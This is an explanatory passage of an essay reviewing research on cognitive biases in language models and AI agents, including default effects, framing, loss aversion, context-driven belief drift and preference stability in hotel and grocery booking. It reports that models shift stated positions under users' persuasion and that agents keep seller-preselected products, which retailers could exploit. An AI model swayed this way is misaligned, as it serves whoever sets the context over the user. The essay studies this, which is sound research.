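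The researchers conclude that personalisation amplified the shift, but the difference of 0.29 points is small relative to the variation between debates and could be due to chance. The larger movement is harder to attribute to chance, but it doesn't necessarily show that users pulled the model toward their views, because GPT-4o began with a position the researchers had assigned it. If it would normally take a moderate view on school GPS trackers, its arguments could drift back to that view during the debate, which would look like a concession. The researchers didn't measure such drift, since the model in the reading group had no conversation and they recorded its change as zero.

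An experimenter could separate the two explanations by first asking GPT-4o for its view without assigning it a side. If GPT-4o was then assigned a side and moved past its original view toward the user's, the user's words must have done more than weaken its adherence to the assigned side.

GPT-4o shifted its stance about as often after messages with an emotional appeal or a personal story (40% each) as after messages with a logical argument (41%). A model that weighed evidence carefully should usually respond more to arguments than to emotional appeals. But many messages combined several of these, so the percentages can't isolate the effect of each. Participants noticed the model's shifts but underestimated them.

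Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied longer exposure, using other models or long texts instead of a human user. They asked each model for its position, had it debate, read or do research, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. After reading political texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2%. Online research had less effect, changing 1.7% to 10.8% of positions.

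Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or action implied a position. Such a choice is closer to a preference than a stated opinion is. Debate changed about 40% of these choices for both GPT-5 and Claude, and Claude's actions changed more than its statements did. Repeating the tasks with only irrelevant text in between would show how many of these choices would have changed without the debate.

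The earlier words in the debates were arguments, so they could have acted as evidence. Replacing them with bad arguments of the same length for the same side would test this. If the models shifted just as far, the quality of the arguments had little effect on the shift.

For the reading task, Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of specific information from that of general framing. On a smaller set of questions, three conservative texts changed 90% of Grok 4's positions. They still changed 83.3% with the 50 most relevant sentences blacked out, and 90% with 200 blacked out. The researchers conclude that the broader framing mattered more than specific information. However, the 50 most relevant sentences alone also changed 90% of the positions, so either part of the text was enough for Grok. A long political book with 200 sentences missing also still contains plenty of arguments,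 and the author's political side is still obvious. A cleaner test would use the same author's writing on an unpolitical subject, such as gardening, with the author's name removed. If Grok's political answers still changed, neither arguments nor a known political position could explain it.

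## Why would a system with nothing to lose choose this way?

Explanations of these effects in people usually appeal to feelings or effort. Giving up a mug feels like a loss, changing a form takes time, and people often regret a bad outcome more if they caused it by acting. None of these explanations fits a language model well. It has no mug to give up, and in the number games it had to type an answer whether or not it kept the default.

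Four other explanations don't involve loss, effort or regret. A model may imitate people, in which case it should share the biases its training text describes, and its attitude should change when it is given text about people with a different one. The tendency may come from one stage of training. If researchers swap that stage between models, the tendency should then either stay with the model or move with the training data. A model may treat a default as advice, so it should follow the default less when told that someone picked it at random. Or it may continue patterns in its context, in which case text it can repeat should influence it most. More than one of these explanations could be true.

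### Copying people's choices

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested imitation with two invented currencies. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B that Tenits and Tanas were worth exactly the same, but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure payment and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the sure payment was also 10, in 37.5% of runs the model took it in the popular currency but not in the other one.

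This could be sensible, since a currency that everyone prefers may be easier to spend. But in 17% of runs, the model made the same choice even when the sure payment was only 5, half the value of the lottery. The people in the prompt had given up at most about 8% of their money to get Tenits, so in these runs the model gave up far more than the people it was copying.

In a second experiment, the people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were equal. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In its written answers, GPT-4o always treated these choices as a sign that people liked Tenits better. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copy behaviour without working out what it implies.

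That conclusion is less secure because the prompt introduced the examples with the words "people tend to treat them differently". A reader could reasonably think the examples were meant to show a preference, even if they were badly chosen. Rerunning the test without that sentence would show whether the models draw the same inference from the choices alone.

### Copied and understood loss aversion

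The next experiments dealt with loss aversion directly. The models read about people who could accept or reject coin flips that would win them $6 or lose them between $2 and $7. In one version, the people were loss averse, and 75% rejected the bet that risked $6 to win $6. In the other, they were gain seeking, and 65% accepted it. The models then decided whether to accept the same six bets. In a further experiment, the models read the abstract of a scientific review of loss aversion before deciding.

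Yechiam and Tarabeih estimated a loss weight from the point where a model stopped accepting possible losses. A model that accepts a possible loss of $3 but rejects $4 has a loss weight of 1.75. The weight is 1.35 for a model that stops after $4, 1.10 after $5, and 0.93 after $6.

| Text in the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse people, sample of 10,583 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss-averse people, sample of 43 | 1.22 | 1.74 |
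| Gain-seeking people, sample of 10,583 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain-seeking people, sample of 43 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Abstract reporting a loss weight of 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Abstract reporting a loss weight of 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Qwen's scores in the first four rows are almost exactly what it would get by rejecting only the bets that most people rejected. In the loss-averse version, most people rejected any bet with a possible loss of $4 or more. In the gain-seeking version, most people rejected only the bet with a possible loss of $7. Since the bets were the same, Qwen could have gotten these scores without understanding loss aversion.

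The abstracts are a harder test because a model has to use a general finding to decide on particular bets. A person with a loss weight of 1.96 would accept a loss of $3, which feels like $5.88, and reject a loss of $4, which feels like $7.84. That person would score 1.75, and GPT-4o scored 1.79. GPT-4o seems to have understood the idea well enough to apply it, which fits poorly with the paper's title. But it lacked a stable attitude of its own, since it adopted whichever one the text described.

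Even so, the experiment doesn't show that models pick up biases from papers they happen to read. The prompt included an instruction to answer "using *only* the information provided below", so a model that obeyed had to answer as the abstract implied. GPT-4o's answers also shifted, though less, when it read the full papers. Mentioning such a paper earlier in an unrelated conversation would be a better test.

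Yechiam and Tarabeih also found that sample size made no difference, which they see as another sign of shallow copying. But 43 people are enough to establish the direction of the effect. If the population were evenly split on the $6 bet, only about one in a thousand samples of that size would have 75% rejecting it.

GPT-4o's score without any abstract, 1.09, is the strongest evidence against imitation as a general explanation. Yechiam and Tarabeih describe this score as slight loss aversion, but a calculator that accepted every bet with a positive expected payoff and declined the even one would score 1.10. GPT-4o's training text almost certainly included a great deal about loss aversion, yet the model chose like the calculator until the prompt described loss-averse people. Text in the context therefore affected these choices much more than text seen in training.

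### Swapping the training data

Developers first train an assistant to predict the next token in a huge collection of text (pretraining), then train it on examples of requests and good responses (instruction tuning). *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared models before and after instruction tuning and found that the tuned ones were usually more biased. One test measured the certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes over risky ones with a higher expected payoff. The original GPT-3 scored 0.00 on a scale from −1 to 1, and two tuned versions scored 0.24 and 0.67.

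Tuning may have made an existing tendency visible by teaching the model to answer properly, rather than causing the bias. A model that barely understands the question and answers at random scores zero, just as an unbiased model does.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by swapping the finetuning data. They used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and assistants, while Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. They finetuned each model on each dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details like the order of the examples. Then they measured 32 biases, 30 of them with the management questions by Malberg and colleagues.

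Overall, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same tuning data. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the groups overlap, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.03. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had tuned. They conclude that biases mainly originate in pretraining. The direction is clear, but 0.10 is a weak grouping. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the effect attributed to pretraining could reflect any difference between the two models before tuning.

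The average for 32 biases says little about any one of them. These are the average scores for the four that matter most here:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu data | OLMo, Flan data | T5, Tulu data | T5, Flan data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Status quo bias | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

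The framing effect varies with the pretrained model, as the researchers' conclusion suggests, but loss aversion varies with the tuning data. All six runs with Tulu scored above zero for loss aversion, and five of the six with Flan scored below zero. Among 32 biases, a few such patterns will appear by chance, and neither of these holds in the versions that the original developers had tuned more thoroughly. In those versions, T5 had the larger framing effect (0.44, compared with 0.35 for OLMo), and OLMo scored −0.02 for loss aversion despite its training on Tulu.

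The experiment can't show where status quo bias comes from. OLMo scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 in three runs on Tulu with the same model and data. That range is wider than the gap between any two averages in the row. If a random seed can turn a preference for change into a preference for the status quo, it's not surprising that studies of different models disagree about the bias's direction.

The endowment scores are more consistent. Nine of the twelve runs gave a negative score, two rounded to zero and one was positive. The reversed endowment effect doesn't depend on naming prices in dollars, but it may be more common in small models, since GPT-4o scored slightly above zero on the same questions.

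### A default as a hint

People may infer from a default what the person who set it recommends. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) studied this inference in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, using four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They found that policymakers' choice of default can reveal their attitudes, and that this explains part of the default effect. If a government makes everyone a donor unless they object, people may conclude that the government thinks they should donate. The title of a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, states the same conclusion. McKenzie later added, in a comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, that people are sensitive to how trustworthy the source of a default is.

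This explanation needs no attachment to the default, and a weak hint is enough to produce a large effect. Suppose a shop preselects the better of two products 70% of the time. A shopper who knows nothing else should keep the default every time, because it is the better product in 70% of cases. A shopper who is 60% confident in the other product should also keep it. Bayes' rule gives the default a probability of

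(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.61.

If the shopper learns that the shop preselected a product at random, the 0.7 and 0.3 both become 0.5. The default's probability then falls back to 0.4, so the shopper should switch.

An assistant has reasons to infer more than a person would. Its training rewards it for working out what somebody wants from a few lines of text, and in most requests every line has a purpose. It usually can't see who built the form or ask a colleague whether the tick means anything. It also learns to give weight to developers' instructions, and a line such as "Your extraction this round: 18" resembles one.

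The evidence from agents is mixed. Expert labels had almost no effect on shopping agents that were told the user distrusted experts, as this explanation predicts, but those labels were open recommendations. In the extraction game run by Montero-Porras and colleagues, the default had the strongest average pull when it was 18, the number a selfish player would pick anyway. This also fits the explanation, because a hint is more believable when it points to a defensible choice.

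The default wordings fit less well. If models follow defaults as advice, "The system suggests 26" should work better than a sentence that describes 26 as pre-filled. For GPT-5.4 it worked much worse, with a probability of 0.38 instead of 0.88. For GPT-5.4 Nano it worked better, with 1.00 instead of 0.86, and for Qwen3.5 both wordings gave 0.90. Montero-Porras and colleagues leave open whether the defaults work as instructions, as anchors or in some other way.

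Telling the grocery agents that the preselection was random would test this explanation. If the share that kept the preselected product fell from 92% to about 50%, that would mean the agents had been treating the preselection as a hint.

### How a model continues a pattern

Suppose the context contains the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. The obvious next token is C, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses this example to explain how a small model predicts it. The model needs two attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another.

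The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also carries the information "comes after B". When the model reaches the second B, the later head, which researchers call an induction head, locates the position with that information and raises the probability of C as the next token.

The same steps work on text the model has never seen, because they depend only on what appeared earlier in the context. If a conversation contains "I'd book the Alder" and the model has just written "I'd book the", an induction head would raise the probability of "Alder", regardless of the hotel's price or location.

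*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that such heads also matter in large models and for patterns looser than exact repetition. Researchers have traced the full circuit in small models, but the evidence for large ones is less direct, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as primarily behavioural.

This ability comes from the training text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites a study by Aoyama and Wilcox in which the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training text determined whether induction heads formed. People often repeat themselves in writing, so a model that learns to predict their text also learns to repeat.

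A single number can influence a model even without much of a pattern. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested anchoring in six small models, several of which, including GPT-2, had no instruction training. A high number in the prompt usually raised their estimates. Obedience to instructions can't explain this effect in GPT-2, so some of a default's influence may also come from just appearing in the text.

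### Why its own answers are easy to repeat

An assistant's earlier replies are unusually easy to continue from because they follow the same marker, have the same style and length, and often answer a similar question. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, examined models' attention during generation. When generating the tenth token of a new reply, for example, models attended heavily to tokens around the tenth position in earlier replies, as if following a template. As the conversation grew, attention to the model's own replies increased, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

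Attention patterns don't prove that a model is copying, but clearing the history raised scores substantially. Across eight kinds of task, such as mazes and web shopping, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with the full history and 68.9 when the software regularly deleted all but the latest exchange. Part of this gain could come from the text being shorter.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the effect of a conversation's content separately from its length. Their models kept a running total, adding a number in each turn, and the researchers replaced the earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. At turn 100, the models made more mistakes when the history contained more errors, although its length was the same. Because the total kept changing, the models were continuing a pattern of unreliable arithmetic rather than repeating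 a particular wrong number. The effect also appeared in larger models, but not in models with a reasoning mode.

The questions in both experiments had correct or at least better answers. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing preferences by asking GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers may track their staff. With no prior conversation, the models departed from their usual answer less than 5% of the time. They switched in 18% of responses when the conversation presented the opposite view as the user's, and in 28% when it presented that view as the assistant's own earlier reply, even though the researchers had written that reply.

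This result best separates continuation from advice, because a model's own previous "yes" gives it almost no new information, while a user's opinion is at least a hint about what the user wants. But the advantage didn't extend to other tasks. Wrong answers from the user and the assistant did about equal damage in a spatial reasoning test. In programming, the user's wrong answers did more damage, even though the assistant's mistake appeared in five earlier turns.

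Simple copying also doesn't explain why Gemma stuck to an answer only when the prompt attributed it to Gemma. An induction head would copy the letter no matter who had given it. The pattern would have to include the speaker, so that the model continues "this assistant answered A" rather than just "A". Gemma could have learned this from human conversations, because people tend to repeat their own opinions more than other people's.

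### Which explanation covers which effect

The table compares imitation, advice and continuation with the main effects in models. It has no column for training stage because any of the other three could come from pretraining or tuning.

| Effect in models | Imitation of people | Cue read as advice | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a preselected option | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Preferring change to the status quo | No | Possibly | No |
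| Choosing differently for gains and losses | Yes | Partly | No |
| Keeping its own earlier answer | Partly | No | Yes |
| No endowment effect | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reversed endowment effect | Only with an extra assumption | No | No |

Default effects have many possible explanations, and we can't identify the right one from the size of the effect alone. Continuation explains them only partly, because Llama 3.3 almost never chose 26 as its number, however the prompt presented it. The preference for change is more informative, because a model that copied human bias would favour the status quo, whereas one that looks for hints in the prompt might infer that something is wrong with the current arrangement.

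The effect of gain and loss wording is the strongest evidence for imitation, because the reversal appears within a single question, where the model has no earlier answer to continue. Imitation also fits an odd result from Bini and colleagues, whose models became more biased after reading a summary of the human biases and a warning to avoid them. The wording can also be a hint, since a speaker who dwells on losses may be suggesting that something needs to change.

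The advice and continuation explanations are both consistent with the absence of an endowment effect. The sentence "You have just been given this mug" doesn't recommend a price or contain a number to repeat, so neither explanation gives an assistant a reason to ask a higher or lower price for the mug.

Imitation could produce the reversed gap if the models learned from descriptions of completed sales rather than from psychology experiments. In any completed sale, the lowest price the seller would have accepted is no higher than the most the buyer would have paid. A model that had learned this pattern would put the "minimum" below the "maximum", as Qwen3-4B did. But imitation can then explain a gap in either direction, depending on which texts one assumes the model copied. It would predict the direction only if someone identified those texts first, for instance by training small models on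 different mixtures of sales records and psychology papers and asking each to price a mug.

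## Is it a mistake for an assistant's choice to depend on context?

Suppose an assistant recommends the Alder hotel when a booking page has the Alder ticked, and the Birch when the page has the Birch ticked. The hotels and the user are the same in both cases, so at least one recommendation is wrong if one hotel is better for the user and the tick has no bearing on which. If neither hotel is better, or the tick does bear on which is better, following the context can be reasonable.

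### The case for ignoring the description

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman call the principle behind this argument invariance, which means that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. In their view, it is so basic that most theories of choice assume it without stating it.

One of their examples concerns two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and its aftermath and 34 are alive after five years. With radiation, all 100 survive the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. When people read these figures as survival rates, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% when they read them as death rates. Experienced physicians were no less affected than patients.

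Violating invariance can also cost money. In another experiment, 150 people made two decisions at once. In the first, 84% chose a certain gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87% chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a certain loss of $750. Together, these popular options give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. People always chose the better combination when they saw the combined figures. An assistant can't combine the figures if the user asks about each decision in a separate chat.

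Tversky and Kahneman describe two ways to guarantee invariance, which means making the same choice however the options are described. One is to convert every description into a standard form before choosing. Software could do this for an assistant by giving death rates and survival rates together, or by clearing any ticked boxes on a form before the model reads it. The other is to value every gamble by its expected payoff, which is roughly what some reasoning models do.

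Dependence on defaults also gives power to whoever sets them. Dean notes that defaults in public policy are commonly defended on the grounds that they only affect people without a strong preference. That is less reassuring for an assistant that knows little about its user and so has few strong reasons to choose anything. When grocery agents keep a preselected product about nine times out of ten, the shop has in effect chosen the groceries. A shop that finds a trick that works on one model can use it on every customer whose agent runs on that model.

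### Equivalent words can carry different information

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that invariance requires a stricter definition of equivalent descriptions. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, report that speakers are more likely to call a measuring cup with water at the halfway mark "half empty" if it was full earlier. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore infer something about the earlier water level as well as the current one.

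Speakers also reveal their opinions by how they choose to describe the same facts. In an earlier study, people gave a research team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie gave other people background on either an excellent team or a poor one and had them describe its record to a manager. Those told about the excellent team were more likely to mention successes. A manager who hears about 30 successes therefore has some reason to think that the speaker rates the team highly.

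This defence requires that speakers choose their words for a reason and that the reason support the listener's response. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established both for gambles described as gains or losses. Those questions use the same wording for the safe option and the risky one, so it's hard to see how the wording could be a reason to choose either. The defence therefore doesn't yet excuse models that reverse their choice in the 1979 pair.

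McKenzie and colleagues also questioned Kahneman's claim that people want to satisfy invariance. They described a doctor who could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of people or that 20% remain sick. Just over half of participants thought letting the wording influence the decision would be in the patient's interest. Reading arguments for or against this view made no significant difference. In another experiment, 45% of participants rated ground beef differently when it was described as "85% lean" than when it was described as "15% fat", and on average those participants considered the difference slightly reasonable.

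The user's view of whether this dependence is a mistake matters more than the model's. A developer could show users two recommendations that differ only because the question was worded differently, and ask whether they would want an assistant to behave that way. Users might accept a change prompted by a doctor's wording but object to one prompted by an advertiser's.

### A user's preset and a seller's preset

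Suppose an assistant is booking a flight, and the user's travel profile has "refundable fares" switched on. The user turned it on last year and hasn't mentioned it since. The refundable fare costs $40 more. The assistant should normally book it, because the setting records the user's decision.

We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose half of all users prefer refundable fares at this price. Of those who do, 60% have switched the setting on, compared with 5% of those who don't. The probability that a user with the setting on prefers a refundable fare is

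(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.92.

An assistant that ignored the setting because it doesn't change the fares would be discarding good evidence. If the price difference were $400, the assistant should probably ask the user.

If an airline's payment page ticks a $25 travel insurance box for every passenger, the tick, like a random default, is no evidence that a particular passenger needs insurance. The assistant should look at the cost of the trip and any cover the user already has, and decide as if the box were unticked. If the airline ticked only its most profitable extras, the tick could even count slightly against buying them.

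The two presets may look identical in the text the model receives. The software could label each one with its source, such as "set by the user in March" or "set by the website". An experimenter could then swap the labels while keeping the same options ticked. An assistant that treats ticks as evidence of what the user wants should follow the user's presets much more often than the website's. If it follows both equally, its behaviour is hard to defend as a sensible inference.

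### When neither option is better

The argument for invariance also assumes what economists call completeness, which means that for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If two hotels are equally good, a $1 discount on one makes it better. But someone who is torn between a quiet hotel and a central one will usually still be torn after a $1 discount on one. This person prefers neither hotel but doesn't consider them equally good.

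McKenzie and colleagues give imprecise values as one reason for this. Suppose a user says that quiet matters two to three times as much as location. The value of a hotel is then w × quiet + location, where w is somewhere between 2 and 3. The Alder scores 5 for quiet and 5 for location, while the Birch scores 4 and 6. The Alder's lead is

(5w + 5) − (4w + 6) = w − 1.

This is positive for every w between 2 and 3, so the Alder is better. If the Birch scores 7.5 for location instead, the Alder's lead becomes w − 2.5, which is negative when w is 2 and positive when w is 3. The user's stated priorities then no longer determine which hotel is better, so an assistant that picks whichever hotel is ticked on the page isn't going against anything the user asked for.

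An experimenter could therefore test whether an assistant's dependence on defaults is excusable by giving it these priorities and preselecting each hotel in turn. The default should make no difference when the Birch scores 6 for location, but it may when the Birch scores 7.5. In the grocery experiment, the agents knew nothing about the user's tastes, so keeping the preselected milk may not have been a mistake, even though the default had a strong effect.

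Several economists have explained why a chooser might keep what it has when neither option is better, even though it could just as well flip a coin. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, points out that behavioural economists usually let a person's preferences change with what they own. The same person with and without a mug then counts as two different choosers, so we can't say whether a trade made them better off. If the person has one unchanging but incomplete set of preferences, keeping the status quo is consistent with self-interest.

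The economist Truman Bewley proposed a similar rule for decisions under uncertainty. Masatlioglu and Ok's *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005) develops a two-step version, which Dean describes. The chooser first looks for options clearly better than the current one. If it finds any, it takes the best of them. Otherwise, it keeps the current option.

For example, a user might have a $36 phone plan with 40 GB of data. A $30 plan with 20 GB is cheaper but includes less data, so if the user's priorities don't determine which plan is better, the rule is to keep the current one. If a $33 plan with 40 GB becomes available, the rule is to switch, because it offers the same data for less.

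*Choices without preferences* (2025) distinguishes a chooser's preferences from the policy it uses to act on them. On this account, cautious policies explain the endowment effect and attachment to the status quo better than loss aversion does. A model that shows no loss aversion in coin-flip bets could therefore still have a reason to keep the status quo.

The philosopher Jacob Nebel offers a different defence in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*. He argues that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational, and discusses the view that we should favour valuable things that already exist. This view might support a family's choice to return to its usual holiday cottage instead of a slightly better one, but it offers little support for keeping an option just because a website preselected it.

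### Two swaps that end in a loss

Incomplete preferences can leave a chooser worse off after a series of steps that each look reasonable. Let A be a room at the Alder for $150, A-minus the same room for $160, and B a room at the Birch. A is better than A-minus, but the user's priorities don't rank B against either.

A user who has A could reasonably swap it for B, since neither is better. They could then reasonably swap B for A-minus, which is the room they started with but costs $10 more.

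This can't happen to someone who is exactly indifferent between A and B. They consider B as good as A and therefore better than A-minus, so they refuse the second swap. *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (Mandler, 2009) shows that indifference and a missing preference look the same in a single choice and differ only over a sequence. Researchers who ask each question only once therefore can't distinguish them.

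The user can avoid the loss by never taking anything worse than an option they have already given up. They can still swap A for B, but must then refuse A-minus because it is worse than A. Following this rule requires a record of past choices, because the options at the second swap are B and A-minus, and comparing those two rooms gives no reason to refuse. McKenzie and colleagues likewise conclude that rational choice with incomplete preferences requires some dependence on history.

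Keeping the current option unless something is clearly better also prevents the loss, because the user never swaps A for B, and it requires less information. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, recommends this rule as a general protection against harm.

However, it can miss improvements. Suppose the user could swap A for B and then B for A-plus, which is the same Alder room at a lower price of $140. If they refuse the first swap, they never get the cheaper room. *Why Not Subagents*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, covers a policy for this situation called the Caprice Rule. An agent with incomplete preferences that follows this rule can still get A-plus, but only if it looks ahead and sees that both swaps are available.

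Some philosophers think a rational chooser shouldn't need such protections. Johan Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that avoiding these losses by resolutely sticking to a plan creates other problems. In the hotel example, the user has no preference for B over A-minus, so it may seem odd to refuse A-minus because of what happened earlier. This seems less troubling when an assistant acts for someone else, because the user bears the cost of the whole sequence and would probably want to know that they gave up the same room for $10 less.

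### What a shortened transcript leaves out

The swap example has a consequence for stateless assistants, although this is an inference from how they work, not an experimental result. Suppose an assistant moves a user's booking from the Alder at $150 to the Birch, and the application then shortens the transcript to "Current booking: the Birch." The next day, the Alder is available for $160. The model can't refuse it because the user gave up the same room at $150, since that fact is no longer in the context.

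The loss could grow if this kept happening. The assistant might move the user back to the Birch, lose the record again, and later accept the Alder at $170. But if the user's priorities make the Birch clearly better once the Alder costs more than $200, the user can lose at most $50 a night this way.

An assistant that keeps the current booking unless another option is clearly better would be safe even with the shortened transcript, as long as the summary included the current booking. If the summary also left that out, the assistant wouldn't know which booking to keep.

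This complicates the advice to start fresh conversations so that a model's earlier answers don't sway it. A fresh conversation removes the assistant's arguments for the Birch, which may improve its judgement, but it also removes the price of the room the user gave up, which can cost the user money. The application could save a short list of abandoned options and their prices without saving the earlier recommendations. It could also apply the rule itself by removing any offer worse than one on the list before the model sees it, so the model wouldn't need to read the list.

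An experimenter could test this by offering the two swaps to assistants given a full transcript, a shortened one, or a shortened one plus the list. If the inference is right, assistants given only the shortened transcript should end up with the $160 room more often than the others.

### What an assistant chooses in every context

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) proposed a way to find any preference underlying choices that change with context, without first deciding which choices are mistakes. They describe each choice by its menu and an "ancillary condition", such as a default or a status quo label. Salant and Rubinstein call this condition a frame.

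Under their main criterion, option x ranks above option y only if the chooser never picks y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition. If the conditions lead to conflicting choices, the two options stay unranked.

In the earlier example, three hotels have values of 10, 9 and 6, and the default gets a bonus of 2. The third hotel scores at most 8, so the chooser never picks it when either of the others is available, and both rank above it. The chooser picks the first hotel in some conditions and the second in others, so those two stay unranked, even though the first has a higher value. In this example, the method detects only differences larger than the bonus.

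Language models need a looser version, because their answers vary at random and a single stray answer would break a rule based on "never". One option is to require the model to pick x over y more than half the time in every context. In the earlier example with two hotels, the assistant picked the Alder in most runs even when the Birch was preselected. It therefore prefers the Alder by this standard, although the default clearly affects its choices.

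The result depends on which contexts count. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser, but they want each exclusion justified. With assistants, we would also have to exclude prompts that add relevant facts about the user, such as "I'm travelling with a baby". If we included every possible prompt, no preference would hold across all of them, because someone could instruct the model to pick the other hotel.

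A preference that survives every context isn't necessarily a good one. Bernheim and Rangel designed their method for people choosing for themselves, whose choices are some guide to their own welfare. An assistant that always booked the most expensive hotel would have a perfectly stable preference and serve most users badly. (Bernheim, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, later wrote that he no longer fully agreed with all of his earlier positions on the subject.)

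### How stable are models' preferences?

Researchers disagree about whether models have coherent preferences. *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues in which a model divided budgets consistently, sometimes more consistently than people. It also cites critics, including Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who question whether current tests can reliably detect stable preferences.

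In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between hotel rooms on a user's behalf. Each model made 240 choices, each between two rooms that differed in price and six features. The researchers fitted a formula that gives a weight to price and to each feature, then divided each feature's weight by the price weight to estimate how much extra the model would pay for that feature.

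The formula predicted Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices with a fit of 0.92, on a scale where 0 means the features don't help and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.80 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.63. Several smaller models were too erratic to analyse and often picked the first room regardless of its features.

A good fit shows that a model weighs features consistently across many pairs of rooms described in the same way, but the weights could still change in another context. Dean makes the same distinction for people. Many theories of status quo bias assume that someone chooses consistently as long as the status quo stays fixed, and differently when it changes.

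The researchers also swapped the order of the two rooms, which should make no difference. The table shows how much extra each model would pay per night, in Hong Kong dollars, in the original order and then in the swapped one. The last column comes from an earlier study of people and is only a point of comparison, since there is no correct price for a view.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
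|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |
| Smartphone in room | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |

All three models valued club access most in both orders, and Gemini's figures changed fairly little. But GPT-4o's price for a harbour view tripled, while Llama's fell by more than half. Some of these changes could be estimation error, since GPT-4o's weight on the view wasn't distinguishable from zero in the original order.

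Even club access's top ranking may depend on its description, which was longer than the others and mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. When Reusens and colleagues removed those details, all three models' willingness to pay for it fell by about half. Llama's fell to HK$864, well below its earlier figure for free cancellation. A longer description of the harbour view, with sunsets and famous people's boats, nearly doubled Gemini's willingness to pay for the view and more than quadrupled that of the other two models.

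Hotels could probably exploit this, as Reusens and colleagues warn, but the longer descriptions also contain information. A club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that might not, so a model should pay more when the description mentions breakfast. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter could describe the same breakfast in five words and in thirty. If the price still doubled, the extra information couldn't be the reason.

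Information about the user had even larger effects, many of them sensible. When the prompt described a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini always picked the cheaper room. Room prices were multiples of HK$400 (about $52), so the study can't show whether Gemini would have refused a much better room for a dollar more. For a business traveller whose company was paying all expenses, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK$92,562 a night. The most expensive room cost only HK$3,200, so this figure means that price had almost no effect on Gemini's choices, which is reasonable given the prompt.

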